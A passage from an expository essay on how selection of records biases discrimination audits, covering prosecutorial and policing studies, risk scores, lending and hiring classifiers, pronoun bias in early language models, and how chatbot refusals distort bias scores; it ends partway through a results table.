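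In *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020) argued that it is often possible to audit a later decision using records created by an earlier one. For example, an arrest happens after the police officer perceives the suspect's race but before the prosecutor does. One could imagine an experiment that changes the race stated in the officer's report before the prosecutor reads it. The people in this experiment have already been arrested, so changing the report would not affect which people are in it.

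Let A now be the race stated in the file, S = 1 an arrest and D = 1 a charge. Write D(a) for the decision the prosecutor would make if the file stated race a. The quantity that Gaebler and colleagues want to estimate is the average of D(1) − D(0) among arrested people. They show that the arrest records are sufficient if two conditions hold. One is *subset ignorability*:

D(a) ⊥ A | X, S = 1, for each value of a.

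This means that among arrested people with the same recorded facts X, the decision the prosecutor would make for a given stated race is unrelated to the person's actual stated race. The other condition, overlap, is that every combination of facts in the data could occur with either race. The analyst can then compare charging rates between the two races among people with the same X and average the differences, weighting each combination of facts by its share of the arrests.

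Overlap fails for the jaywalkers in the earlier example because the records contain no white jaywalkers to compare with minority jaywalkers. An analyst could still compare the two groups in assault cases if the records showed which cases were assaults, but the result would apply only to assaults.

Gaebler and colleagues tested the method on simulated drug arrests. In the simulation, officers arrest Black people more readily than white people who behave in the same way, and are more likely to report a drug deal when the suspect is Black. Prosecutors, who are also biased, see only the report, the criminal record and the stated race. The researchers generated 10,000 datasets for each of 25 combinations of police and prosecutor bias. When the analyst had everything the prosecutor saw, the estimates were accurate on average at every level of police bias, and the 95% confidence intervals contained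 the true value 94% to 96% of the time.

Without the officers' reports, the analyst underestimated the prosecutors' bias at every setting, and the confidence intervals contained the true value only 1% to 30% of the time. Under the model's parameters, 42% of reports on Black people and 38% of those on white people would describe a drug deal if officers wrote a report on everybody they encountered. But officers arrest Black people on weaker grounds, so at a middling level of police bias, the reports describe a deal for about 48% of arrested Black people and 58% of arrested white people. A report of a drug deal raises the chance of a charge by 20 percentage points, so leaving the reports out hides about 2 points of the prosecutors' bias, which ranges from 20 to 40 points in the simulation. The error is small, but the datasets are so large that the confidence intervals are usually too narrow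 to include the true value. The error would be larger if prosecutors relied more on the reports.

The paper then examines real felony arrests in a large American county from 2013 to 2019. The racial comparison uses 25,918 arrests, although the paper's introduction mentions about 20,000. Prosecutors charged 51% of the Black people and 50% of the non-Hispanic white people. After adjustment for criminal history, the alleged offence and other facts in the files, the rate for Black people was 0.8 percentage points lower, with a confidence interval from 1.8 points lower to 0.2 points higher. A similar analysis of 34,871 arrests found that prosecutors charged men 2.5 points more often than comparable women.

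These estimates could be biased because the files lack some information that prosecutors use, such as forensic evidence. Gaebler and colleagues calculated how much a missing factor could change the results. A factor with as much additional explanatory power as criminal history would not change the sign of either result, but one as powerful as the alleged offence could change the sign of the racial result. In the most extreme case they considered, where the missing factor was as powerful as everything in the files except the alleged offence, the racial gap could exceed 13 points. They conclude that race had a limited effect on charging in this county, which is reasonable if the missing evidence is much less important than the factor in that extreme case.

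Even a correct finding of no discrimination by prosecutors would miss any disparity in the arrests, which prosecutors pass on when they treat every file alike. The files include 1,637 cases of alleged drug possession. Prosecutors charged almost the same proportion of Black and white suspects, but 62% of the people they charged were Black, far more than the Black share of the county's population.

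### Does subset ignorability require a coincidence?

In *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* (2020), Knox, Lowe and Mummolo replied that subset ignorability holds only if different biases happen to cancel. Suppose civilians' race is as good as random at the start of an encounter. Stops of minority civilians then include encounters in which officers would stop anyone and encounters in which they would stop only a minority civilian. Stops of white civilians include the first kind, and may include encounters in which officers would stop only a white civilian. For subset ignorability to hold, officers must be equally inclined to use force, on average, in both sets of stops.

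One example from Knox and colleagues has seven encounters. Officers would stop anyone in two of them, only a minority civilian in four and only a white civilian in one. If officers stopped a minority civilian, the chance of force would be 100% in the first kind of encounter, 75% in the second and 50% in the third. The average for the encounters that lead to minority stops is (2 × 100% + 4 × 75%)/6, or about 83%. The average for those that lead to white stops is (2 × 100% + 50%)/3, which is also about 83%, so subset ignorability holds. Knox and colleagues had to choose the numbers carefully to make the averages equal. If the 75% were 65%, the averages would be 77% and 83%, and subset ignorability would fail.

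They also proved that if race is not as good as random at the start, subset ignorability requires the bias from selection to be equal and opposite to the bias from omitted variables. They liken this to seeing a picture of one chair and supposing that it hides a second chair exactly behind it, an image they borrow from Judea Pearl. The set of probability distributions in which the two biases cancel exactly has no volume among all possible distributions.

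The algebra is correct, but the two biases can also cancel because both are zero, and this need not be a coincidence. In the simulated court, a suspect's behaviour affects the charge only through the officer's report. Selecting on arrest creates a new dependence between behaviour and race, but among people with the same report and criminal record, behaviour has no further influence on the prosecutor's decision, because conditioning on the report blocks the causal path from behaviour to the charge. This would be true for any degree of bias in the arrests, so nobody has to tune the numbers to make both biases zero.

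Knox and colleagues accept that the condition holds if nothing unrecorded affects both the stop and the later decision. They reject that assumption for police force because the same officer makes both decisions, often within minutes, and the same suspicion or mood could influence each, but they accept that it may be useful in other settings. Gaebler and colleagues say that discrimination is hard to isolate when one person makes both decisions, and they give police force as their example.

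The mathematical disagreement is fairly narrow. Knox and colleagues originally said that a comparison of stopped people cannot recover even the effect of race on the later decision unless restrictive conditions hold. Gaebler and colleagues show that those conditions are sufficient but not necessary, using a simulated court as a counterexample. This matters for studies of prosecutors' decisions but does little to justify the usual comparison of police use of force. Whether the comparison works in a particular study is an empirical question that depends mainly on how much of what the decision-maker knew is in the records.

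### Different questions about the same stops

Much of the remaining dispute is about which effect to measure. Suppose that if officers had been made to stop the 100 white jaywalkers, they would have used force against 10 of them, the same number as among the minority jaywalkers. Race then makes no difference to the chance of force once an officer has stopped a jaywalker, so the measured effect of discrimination after the stop is zero for jaywalking. It is 10 points for assault and averages about 7 points over the 300 stops.

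Knox and colleagues mainly want to measure the combined effect of the stop and what follows it. By that measure, all 10 uses of force against minority jaywalkers are due to race, because officers would not have stopped white jaywalkers. The combined effect is 10 points. Their figure of 39% for New York also measures a combined effect, so it isn't the share of force that results from how officers treat people after stopping them.

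The combined effect is the better measure of what minority civilians suffer because of their race, but someone deciding whether a particular prosecutor needs retraining should look at the effect of that prosecutor's own decisions. Gaebler and colleagues add that even a combined effect has to be measured from some starting point. If it is measured from when an officer sees a civilian, it leaves out the decision to patrol that street.

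Averaging combined effects only over recorded stops can produce a result with the opposite sign from the bias in both stops and force, as Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2022) show in *A Note on Posttreatment Selection in Studying Racial Discrimination in Policing*. Suppose officers encounter 100 minority and 900 white civilians in similar circumstances. In 20% of encounters they would stop only a minority civilian, in 10% only a white civilian, and in the rest nobody. They use force in half of all stops, so a minority civilian has a 10% chance of facing force and a white civilian 5%. But officers make 20 minority stops and 90 white stops, and in each of these a person of the other race would not have been stopped and so would have faced no force. The average effect of being in the minority over the recorded stops is therefore (20 × 50% − 90 × 50%)/110, or about −32 percentage points. This example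 requires officers to make some stops only because the civilian is white, which Knox and colleagues assume never happens.

Zhao and colleagues recommend a risk ratio for all encounters instead. It divides the chance that a minority civilian faces force by the chance for a white civilian in the same circumstances, whether or not the officer makes a stop. If race is as good as random given the recorded circumstances, then

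causal risk ratio = (ratio of force rates among stops) × (minority odds among stops / minority odds among encounters),

where the minority odds are the number of minority civilians divided by the number of white civilians. The second factor corrects for how much more often officers stop minority civilians. In the example with assaults and jaywalking, the ratio of force rates among stops is 30/40, or 0.75. The minority odds are 2 among stops and 1 among encounters, so the causal risk ratio is 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. This matches the 60 uses of force against minority civilians and 40 against the same number of white civilians.

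The formula requires the racial composition of encounters, but nobody records whom the police see. It doesn't require the total number of encounters, ρ, or the assumption that officers never stop people for being white.

In the New York data, police used force against stopped Black people at 1.29 times the rate for stopped white people. Zhao and colleagues used several surveys as substitutes for data on encounters. A survey of residents of the metropolitan area in New York state gave a causal risk ratio of 13.6. A national survey of people's contact with the police gave 32.3, which fell to 16.7 when they included only respondents from large metropolitan areas. All the estimates were above 10, but the surveys measure who lives in a place or reports contact with the police, not whom officers see. For example, if patrols made the Black-to-white ratio three times as high among encounters as among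 residents, the estimate of 13.6 would fall to about 4.5.

Zhao and colleagues also calculated ratios for each police precinct. One precinct is Central Park, where the census counted 25 residents but the police see many visitors. In a sensitivity analysis, they assumed that 10% of the people officers encountered in each precinct came from the city as a whole. This moved the most extreme estimates towards the others. The surveys also had little information about the circumstances of encounters, which they acknowledge may have inflated their results. The evidence that the usual ratio is too low seems much stronger than the evidence for any particular replacement.

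Better data on encounters would help more than another adjustment to the stop records. Knox and colleagues propose using traffic cameras to take a random sample of passing cars, then matching the number plates to police records. Researchers would then know which drivers the police did not stop, and could compare the chance of a search or use of force among all drivers. They would still need to adjust for differences in driving and the cars, but the cameras could record much of what an officer can see before a stop.

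Recent papers continue to seek measures that are less affected by selection. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) proposes new ones and emphasises data on people's movements, which affect how often they encounter the police. *A scalable Bayesian double machine learning framework* (2025) estimates a causal effect without conditioning on a stop in the way Knox and colleagues criticised. Both papers change what researchers estimate, but neither establishes that ordinary stop records satisfy subset ignorability.

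### A risk score for people already under arrest

The same distinctions apply to a court that runs a risk score on everyone the police arrest. Suppose the score uses only the alleged offence and the person's age, and a high score makes detention before trial more likely. Two groups of 1,000 people, one with A = 1 and the other with A = 0, have the same ages and behaviour. In each group, 100 people commit a serious offence and 400 commit a minor one. The police arrest every serious offender, but only half of the minor offenders with A = 1 and an eighth of those with A = 0.

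| | Offenders | Arrests | High scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1, serious offence | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| A = 1, minor offence | 400 | 200 | 40 |
| A = 0, serious offence | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| A = 0, minor offence | 400 | 50 | 10 |

Among arrested people, 33% of those with A = 1 get a high score (100 of 300), compared with 47% of those with A = 0 (70 of 150). The score appears to favour the group that the police treat more harshly because they arrest so many of its members for minor offences, which usually lead to low scores. In the population, 100 people with A = 1 get a high score, compared with 70 with A = 0, even though the two groups behave identically.

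A risk score is a deterministic rule, so an auditor who compares people with the same inputs will find no difference in their scores, and subset ignorability holds. A prosecutor is harder to audit because they may have relied on evidence that is missing from the file. Whether the groups end up with different outcomes depends on the arrests as well as the score.

The inputs can also reflect the effects of earlier arrests. Suppose the court adds the number of previous arrests to the score, and consider people who have each previously committed four minor offences. At the arrest rates in the example, those with A = 1 would have an average of two previous arrests, and those with A = 0 would have an average of 0.5. The score would tend to rate the A = 1 group as riskier for the same past behaviour. An auditor who matched people on previous arrests would still find no difference, because the comparison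 takes the arrest record as given. Gaebler and colleagues also take criminal histories as given in their study of prosecutors, and state that they are not trying to measure the discrimination behind them.

If a judge sees the score and then decides whether to detain the defendant, the auditor can no longer assume that the file contains every input to the decision. The judge may also respond to how the defendant behaves in court or how well a lawyer argues. An audit of the judge's decisions would need records of these things, or an estimate of how much they could change the result, even if the audit of the score needed neither.

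## Models trained on selected records

In the earlier examples, the classifier was fixed, and selection changed only what an auditor could see of it. If a company trains a classifier on selected records, selection affects the rule the classifier learns. When the company applies that rule to everyone, a dependence that existed only in the selected records can then appear in the whole population. Withholding A from the model does not prevent this if another input is related to A.

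### How a useless input becomes useful

Suppose a lender serves two groups of 1,000 people, and half of each group would repay a loan (Y = 1). Its model's only input, Z, is which of two districts a person lives in. Z matches group membership, A, for 90% of people, and within each group it is unrelated to repayment. If trained on records of all 2,000 people, the model would predict a 0.5 probability of repayment in both districts.

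The training records are complete except that they omit half of the group 1 borrowers who repaid. Perhaps the branch that served group 1 discarded a random half of its files on repaid loans.

| | Repaid | Did not repay | Share who repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z = 1, everyone | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Z = 1, training records | 275 | 500 | 35% |
| Z = 0, everyone | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| Z = 0, training records | 475 | 500 | 49% |

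The model now learns a probability of 0.35 for Z = 1 and 0.49 for Z = 0. If the lender approves anyone whose probability is above 0.4, it approves everyone with Z = 0 and nobody with Z = 1, so it approves 10% of group 1 and 90% of group 0. Each group's approval rate is the same for people who would repay and people who would not. The rule does not use A, but in the full population it fails both demographic parity and equalized odds. To close the gap, the lender would have to retrain the model, not just find the lost files and repeat the audit.

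The selection factor explains the result, with Y in place of D. The records include everyone except half of group 1's repayers, so the factor between Y and A is 0.5. This selection also makes Y depend on Z, though less strongly, because the records contain 55% of the repayers with Z = 1 and 95% of those with Z = 0, a factor of 0.58. If the branch had thrown away half of group 1's files regardless of repayment, both factors would be 1 and the model would have learned 0.5 for both districts.

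Including A as an input would have made the result slightly worse. The model would have learned 0.33 for group 1 and 0.5 for group 0, and the lender would have approved nobody in group 1 and everybody in group 0.

A weaker proxy produces a smaller difference in the learned probabilities, but a threshold can turn it into a larger difference in approval rates. If Z matched A for only 60% of people, the model would learn probabilities of 0.41 and 0.44. A threshold of 0.4 would then approve both groups at the same rate, but a threshold of 0.42 would approve 40% of group 1 and 60% of group 0.

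The lender might not notice the problem. A threshold of 0.4 makes sense if the lender gains 3 units on each loan that a borrower repays and loses 2 on each default. On the training records, the rule earns 475 × 3 − 500 × 2 = 425 units, while approving everyone would earn 250. The rule would therefore also do better in a test on other records from the same branches. But among all 2,000 people, the rule earns 500 units, while approving everyone would earn 1,000.

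These records at least reveal the gap in approval rates. *Consistent Range Approximation for Fair Predictive Modeling* (Zhu, Sabri and colleagues, 2022) gives a toy example in which the records hide the problem completely. A police dataset contains six of nine people, and a model predicts a high risk of crime for anyone who is young or has committed an armed robbery. The model is right about all six, so its error rates are zero for both races, but it makes three mistakes among all nine people. It identifies all three high-risk Black people but only one of the two high-risk white people, although it never uses race. Age is associated with high risk in the police data but is a poor guide to it among the other three people.

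### Which fairness properties survive

The lender's records were selected on both repayment and group. Other kinds of selection do less damage. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) work out which fairness properties a model trained on selected cases is certain to have in the full population, depending on the kind of selection. They assume the model has learned the exact probability of Y given its inputs among the selected cases, which sets aside errors from small samples or a badly chosen model.

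Their causal graphs contain a selection node, with arrows into it from any combination of X, Y and A. The rest of the graph describes how the groups differ:

- Under covariate shift, the groups have different inputs, but people with the same X have the same probability of Y.
- Under label shift, Y is more common in one group, but people with the same Y have the same distribution of X. This could describe a disease that produces the same symptoms in everyone.
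- In the remaining graphs, the probability of Y differs between groups even among people with the same X, and the distribution of X may differ among people with the same Y.

Bayes' rule shows when the learned probabilities are right for the full population:

P(Y | X) / P(Y | X, S = 1) = P(S = 1 | X) / P(S = 1 | X, Y).

The right side equals 1 if selection is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same inputs. For the lender's repayers with Z = 1, the right side is 0.775/0.55, or 1.41. Multiplying the learned probability of 0.355 by 1.41 gives the true probability of 0.5.

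A similar identity links sufficiency in the records to sufficiency in the population. Write R for the model's score. Then

P(Y | R, A) / P(Y | R) = [P(Y | R, A, S = 1) / P(Y | R, S = 1)] × [P(S = 1 | R, A) / P(S = 1 | R)] × [P(S = 1 | Y, R) / P(S = 1 | Y, R, A)].

Sufficiency in the population means the left side is always 1. On the right, the first factor is 1 if sufficiency holds in the records. The second is 1 if selection is unrelated to A among people with the same score, and the third is 1 if selection is unrelated to A among people with the same score and outcome.

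For equalized odds, or separation, the identity is

P(R | Y, A) / P(R | Y) = [P(R | Y, A, S = 1) / P(R | Y, S = 1)] × [P(S = 1 | Y, A) / P(S = 1 | Y)] × [P(S = 1 | Y, R) / P(S = 1 | Y, R, A)].

If all the factors on the right are 1, the property carries over. The factors can also cancel, as they do for the lender's repayers in group 1 with Z = 1, where the factors in the sufficiency identity are 0.94, 0.97 and 1.10 and their product is 1. The model fails sufficiency in the records but satisfies it in the population, because half of the people with either score would repay, whichever group they belong to. Yet it approves 10% of one group and 90% of the other. Pfohl and colleagues warn that a badly fitting model with severe fairness problems can satisfy sufficiency.

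The table below shows the main results. "Yes" means that an ideal model is guaranteed to have the property in the full population. "No" means only that this is not guaranteed. Calibration here means that, within each group, the share of people with Y = 1 equals the score.

| Groups differ by | Selection depends on | Sufficiency | Calibration | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | X, A or both | Yes | Yes | No |
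| Covariate shift | Y alone | Yes | No | No |
| Covariate shift | Y, with X or A | No | No | No |
| Label shift | X alone | If the model uses A | If the model uses A | If it does not use A |
| Label shift | Y alone | If the model uses A | No | If it does not use A |
| Label shift | Y and A | No | No | No |
| Other differences | X, A or both | If the model uses A | If the model uses A | No |
| Other differences | Y alone | If the model uses A | No | No |
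| Other differences | Y, with X or A | No | No | No |

Selection on Y alone makes scores miscalibrated but can leave sufficiency intact. If the records include positive cases at twice the rate of negative ones, everyone's odds double, and a true probability of 0.5 becomes a score of 0.67 in both groups. When selection depends on both Y and A, the odds in each group are multiplied by a different number, so the same score corresponds to a different true probability in each group.

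Under label shift, the features X are independent of A among people with the same outcome Y. By the lemma about blind rules, so is any fixed function of X. Selecting the training cases changes the function the model learns but not the population, so a model that does not use A should satisfy equalized odds even when selection depends on Y and A.

Pfohl and colleagues checked some of these results in a simulation with one numerical input, X. The two groups, A = 0 and A = 1, differed in their distribution of X and in how X related to the outcome. The researchers trained models on 50,000 selected cases and tested them on 20,000 cases from the full population. One selection rule depended on X. Another kept 80% of positive cases and 40% of negative ones. A third kept 80% of negative cases in both groups, but 50% of positive cases with A = 0 and 25% of those with A = 1.

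That third rule has a selection factor of 0.5, the same as in the lender's records. By the same arithmetic, an ideal model that used A would give a person with a true probability of 0.5 a score of 0.38 if A = 0 and 0.24 if A = 1. The simulation's calibration curves, which plot the share of positive cases against the score, agree with the table. Because the simulated data were built to fit the graphs, this agreement is a check on the algebra and not evidence about which kind of selection is common in practice.

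### When selection alone makes a classifier unfair

Zhu, Sabri and colleagues isolate the effect of selection by starting with a population in which training on everyone would produce a fair classifier, then asking when training on selected cases would produce an unfair one. They define fairness as demographic parity, either overall or among people with the same values of certain permitted variables. The second version is equalized odds when Y is the only permitted variable.

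They prove that selection makes such a classifier unfair exactly when it meets two conditions:

- The outcome Y directly affects selection.
- Selection also depends directly on A, or on an input that is still associated with A after conditioning on the permitted variables.

Suppose an input such as Z carries no information about Y in the population. A good model trained on everyone does not use it. If Z and Y both affect selection, S is a collider between them, so Z predicts Y in the selected records and a model trained on those records uses it. If Z is also associated with A, the model's outputs become associated with A as well. If selection depends on Z but not on Y, Z remains uninformative about Y. If selection depends on Y alone, no input that was uninformative in the population becomes informative in the records.

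The proof assumes plentiful data, a learning method that finds the best possible rule, and no exact cancellations. It also assumes that the recorded features include everything, apart from Y, that affects selection. This last assumption matters in practice because an officer's unrecorded suspicion, if it is related to Y, can make an input informative even when Y has no direct effect on who gets into the records.

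Many methods for correcting selection cannot handle selection on the outcome, because they assume that selection is unrelated to Y among people with the same inputs, Y ⊥ S | X. This assumption is called covariate shift, here between the records and the population. Under it, the records contain too many people with some inputs and too few with others, but the outcomes for each value of X are representative. An analyst can then correct the imbalance by giving more weight to underrepresented people.

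For the lender, this would mean weighting the 775 records with Z = 1 by 1.29 and the 975 records with Z = 0 by 1.03, so that each district counts as 1,000 people. The weighting leaves the repayment rate among people with Z = 1 at 35%, so the model learns what it learned before. To correct the model, the lender would need to count each of group 1's repayers twice, but nothing in the records shows that half of them are missing.

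Zhu, Sabri and colleagues tested the theorem on 200,000 synthetic cases in which the outcome was unrelated to the protected variable. They selected training data in five ways, trained a logistic regression on each set and evaluated each model on unselected data. The F1 score in the table, which has a maximum of 1, combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of positive cases that the model classifies as positive.

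| Does Y affect selection? | Does A, or something related to it, affect selection? | F1 score | Gap in equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (random selection) | No | 0.957 | 0.001 |
| No (first version) | Yes | 0.957 | 0.017 |
| No (second version) | Yes | 0.957 | 0.015 |
| Yes | No | 0.957 | 0.002 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.850 | 0.235 |

Only the selection rule that met both conditions caused a large gap. It also made the model less accurate, which gives the organisation using the model its own reason to care about the problem, just as lost profit gives the lender one.

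### Bounding a gap that the records cannot show

The paper's main proposal, consistent range approximation, calculates the range of gaps possible in the full population, given the records and what is known about how cases were selected. Suppose that, within each group, selection depends only on whether an applicant lives in the north or the south of a city. In the records, a classifier approves 60% of group 0's northern applicants and 50% of its southern ones, compared with 55% and 40% for group 1. These four rates are the same in the population as in the records, because nothing else affects selection.

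The share of each group living in each half of the city is unknown. Whatever the shares are, group 0's overall rate cannot exceed 60% and group 1's cannot fall below 40%, so group 0's advantage is at most 20 points. If a census showed that group 0 is split evenly between the halves and that 80% of group 1 lives in the south, the rates would be 55% and 43%, a gap of 12 points. If selection also depended on the outcome, the analyst would have to split the records by outcome too, or by enough other inputs to make selection irrelevant.

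A developer can add the upper limit to the quantity minimized in training, so that training penalizes any gap the population might have. Zhu, Sabri and colleagues tested this on data about incomes, law students' exam results and mortgage applications, after imposing artificial selection on the training data. The method kept the gap in equal opportunity below 0.05 on all three datasets when used at its strictest setting and without outside data. Most of the standard fairness methods failed to remove the gap in most cases, and some did well or badly depending on the selection probabilities, even when the causal graph was the same.

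The strictest setting reduced the F1 score by about 8% on the income data and by less than 1% on the other datasets. Outside statistics can recover some of this loss. When the researchers required demographic parity on the income data, the F1 score was 0.52 without outside statistics and 0.59 with a limited amount. The guarantee depends on correctly listing the variables that affect selection. The researchers knew these variables in their experiments because they had written the selection rules.

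### Résumés, age and Spanish

Research on hiring has also used artificial selection, applied to data from a real experiment. To measure age discrimination, economists sent 40,208 fictitious résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 American cities. Employers called back 19% of applicants aged about 30 and 14% of those aged about 50 or 65, although the résumés were otherwise comparable. In *The Illusion of Fairness*, Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to imitate the employers' callback decisions.

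The longer version that Sariola and colleagues posted in 2025 lists the applicant's age group among the classifiers' inputs, along with a résumé type that partly reflects age. The study therefore cannot show that selection makes a model depend on a variable it does not receive. It can show how selection and biased labels interact, and how easily one can be mistaken for the other.

A common remedy for a disparity in training data is to delete cases until the groups have equal success rates. Sariola and colleagues randomly deleted older applicants who had received no callback until both age groups had the same callback rate. Applied to the whole dataset, this method would remove about 6,300 of the 21,945 older applicants who received no callback. It selects on both the outcome and the protected variable, which caused the lender's problem, but does so deliberately to cancel an existing disparity.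 However, it cannot distinguish applicants whom employers rejected for their age from those they would have rejected anyway.

The researchers also needed better labels for testing, since the employers' decisions were discriminatory. They trained a model to estimate how much being younger raised each applicant's chance of a callback. Then they repeatedly changed one younger applicant's callback to a rejection and one older applicant's rejection to a callback, until the two groups' callback rates were equal. For the whole dataset, this takes about 400 pairs of changes, or 2% of the labels.

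The published procedure picks the older applicants for whom the estimated effect of age is smallest, although according to the paper's explanation, it should pick those whom age affected most. This may be a misprint, but if the code also picks the applicants with the smallest effect, the repaired labels are less trustworthy.

Some résumés list Spanish, which makes a callback more likely. Sariola and colleagues used this to study selection. In the original experiment, Spanish was unrelated to age. They randomly dropped older applicants with Spanish and younger applicants without it, keeping the callback rate for Spanish speakers constant. In the most extreme version, 90% of the younger applicants and 10% of the older ones speak Spanish.

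The table shows the results for a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) after the researchers equalized callback rates in its training data. A false positive is a predicted callback for someone whose label is a rejection. Each number is the false positive rate for younger applicants minus the rate for older ones, so a positive number means a disadvantage for older applicants.

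| Labels in the test data | Spanish unrelated to age | Spanish at 90% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Employers' decisions | −0.031 | −0.08 |
| Repaired labels | 0.042 | 0.145 |

Changing the labels reverses the direction of the gap in both columns, so the reversal does not require selection. Selection does make it much larger, increasing the difference between the two measurements from 7 points to about 22. With a neural network and the most extreme selection, the gap was −0.11 using the employers' decisions and 0.27 using the repaired labels. Without the added selection, the neural network's gap was 0.095 using the repaired labels.

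The resampling changes how many people in each age group speak Spanish. It depends on age and Spanish, which are both inputs, so it should not change the probability of a callback for a given résumé, apart from the adjustment that holds Spanish speakers' callback rate constant. If the test data have the same composition, as the design suggests, a model that rewards Spanish will favour younger applicants even if it has not changed. The rise from 0.042 to 0.145 therefore does not show that the model learned something different.

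The repaired labels are also harder to defend in the resampled data. With the original résumés, an employer who ignored age would call back older and younger applicants at equal rates. In the resampled data, most of the younger applicants have a useful skill that most of the older ones lack, so the same employer would call back younger applicants at a higher rate. Changing labels until the rates are equal may then overstate the discrimination.

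In another experiment, Sariola and colleagues simulated an employer who discriminates twice as much by deleting older applicants who had received callbacks until the gap in callback rates reached 10 points. For the random forest with equalized training data, the gap was −0.038 with the employers' decisions and 0.133 with the repaired labels. The first number is close to the original −0.031, as expected, because equalizing the rates deletes older applicants without callbacks, which restores the earlier proportions and leaves a similar training set with fewer older people. Most of the increase in the second number must therefore come from the test labels, many more of which had to change.

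All the models were poor predictors. Given one applicant who got a callback and one who didn't, the random forest ranked the first higher only about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A better predictor might have responded differently. *Influence of Label and Selection Bias on Fairness Interventions* (2025) uses a similar strategy, adding known amounts of label and selection bias to real datasets with little discrimination. It starts from the premise that the kind of bias affects how well a fairness intervention works.

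### Pronouns in early language models

Text collections are selected too. *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models* (McMilin, 2022) applies the same idea to BERT and RoBERTa, language models from 2018 and 2019 that fill in a missing word. A person's gender is almost independent of their birth year. But people need enough recognition to get a Wikipedia page, and access to the resources needed to gain it has depended on gender more in some periods and countries than in others. Gender and birth year are therefore dependent among people with Wikipedia pages, and a model trained on those pages could learn the dependence as if it held for everyone.

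McMilin gave the models 60 sentences for each year or country, all with the pronoun missing, about someone being a child, a teenager or an adult in that year or country. The probabilities of male and female pronouns varied with the year, from 1801 to 2001, and with the country's position in a ranking of gender equality. The larger versions of the two models did not clearly differ from the smaller ones.

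In a second test, McMilin used sentences about a doctor talking to a patient and put a year between 1901 and 2016 in front of them. When a sentence left the person's gender open, moving from the earliest years to the latest changed the larger RoBERTa model's probability of a female pronoun by between 9 and 20 percentage points. When the sentence made the gender clear, the change was at most half a percentage point. The model seems to have relied on the date only when it lacked better information, much as the lender's model relied on the district.

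These results fit the selection explanation but don't establish it. McMilin did not train models on differently selected text. Older writing also used "he" for people of unknown gender, which could produce the same pattern without any selection of who gets written about. Retraining a model on a collection with equal numbers of men and women from each period would help separate the two explanations.

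## Audits that test a system directly and then leave out some cases

An auditor with access to a system can write the inputs instead of using existing records, toss a coin to set the value of A in each one, and record every output. Economists did much the same when they sent employers fictitious résumés. The auditor, rather than a police officer or branch office, chooses which cases exist, and the coin makes A independent of everything else in them. If the auditor keeps all the outputs, every retention probability is 1, and so is the selection factor. Any difference in outputs too large to be chance must then come from A.

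Direct testing also avoids a problem with complaints. Xu and colleagues point out that people who are treated unfairly are more likely to ask an agency to check their results, so the cases that reach the agency are not representative.

This protection ends if the auditor drops cases based on something that happened after the coin toss. Coppock (2019), in *Avoiding Post-Treatment Bias in Audit Experiments*, discusses experiments in which researchers send requests to employers, landlords or legislators and vary the sender's apparent race or gender. Researchers often want to compare the quality of the replies as well as their number, but only some requests get replies, and the name on the request affects which ones do. Suppose legislators answer every letter from group 0, but answer group 1 only when they are in a friendly mood. The replies to group 1 will then be friendlier on average, although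 the legislators treat that group worse. *How Conditioning on Posttreatment Variables Can Ruin Your Experiment* (2019) describes similar practices, such as dropping participants who fail a check on whether they noticed the treatment, and adds that many applied researchers seem unaware of the danger.

### A language model that refuses some prompts

Suppose an auditor sends a language model 100 prompts about people of one nationality (group 1) and the same 100 prompts about people of another (group 0). In each group, the model would give hostile answers to 40 of the prompts if it answered them. It refuses 30 of those 40 for group 1 and none of the 40 for group 0.

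| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 100 | 100 |
| Hostile if answered | 40 | 40 |
| Refusals | 30 | 0 |
| Answers | 70 | 100 |
| Hostile answers | 10 | 40 |
| Hostile share of answers | 14% | 40% |

The model has the same underlying rate of hostility toward each group, but it refuses 30% of prompts about group 1. An auditor who discards the refusals and scores the remaining answers finds a much lower rate of hostility toward group 1. With D = 1 for a hostile answer, the retention probability is 0.25 for hostile answers about group 1 and 1 for everything else, so the selection factor is 0.25.

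Including the refusals and scoring them as harmless makes the comparison more lopsided, at 10% against 40%. Counting useful answers instead gives 60 civil answers in each group. A refusal may be better for someone who would otherwise have read an insult, so it isn't clear which count an auditor should prefer.

The auditor cannot tell from the refusal rate alone in which direction, if any, refusals distort the result, because there are no answers to the refused prompts to examine. If the model refused 30 of the 60 harmless prompts for group 1, 40 of its 70 answers would be hostile, or 57%, and it would look crueller to group 1 than to group 0. If it refused 12 of the 40 hostile prompts and 18 of the 60 harmless ones, 28 of its 70 answers would be hostile, which is the correct 40%.

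The auditor could compare only the prompts that the model answered for both nationalities. If the same 40 prompts produce hostile drafts for both groups, this leaves 70 pairs with 10 hostile answers in each group, and the false gap disappears. But this works only if the model always responds to a given prompt the same way. Suppose every prompt has a 40% chance of producing a hostile draft each time it is run, and the model withholds three-quarters of its hostile drafts about group 1. About 70 pairs again remain, but 14% of the answers about group 1 are hostile, compared with 40% of those about group 0. Matching on inputs fails here for the same reason it failed for randomized rules.

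### What a refusal filter removed

In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) examined this kind of filtering, which is common in bias audits of chatbots. They gave three small language models prompts about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. They collected 360 responses about feelings, such as how the model would feel about renting a room to the person, and 360 about actions, such as whether to give the person housing assistance.

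All 154 confirmed refusals came from one model, Llama 3.1. It refused 43 of the 60 feelings prompts about North Koreans and 20 of the 60 about Americans. It refused 58 of the 60 actions prompts about North Koreans and 33 of the 60 about Americans.

The researchers scored the responses with seven instruments, first without the refusals and then with them. Two were lists of loaded words, one was a classifier trained on toxic comments, and four were language models acting as judges. The table gives the score for North Korean prompts divided by the score for American prompts, so a number above 1 means the instrument measured more bias against North Koreans than against Americans. The table leaves out the toxicity classifier and two of the judges, which flagged either almost everything or nothing.

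| Instrument | Feelings, answers only | Feelings, with refusals | Actions, answers only | Actions, with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-Lexicon (word list) | 2.16 | 1.95 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
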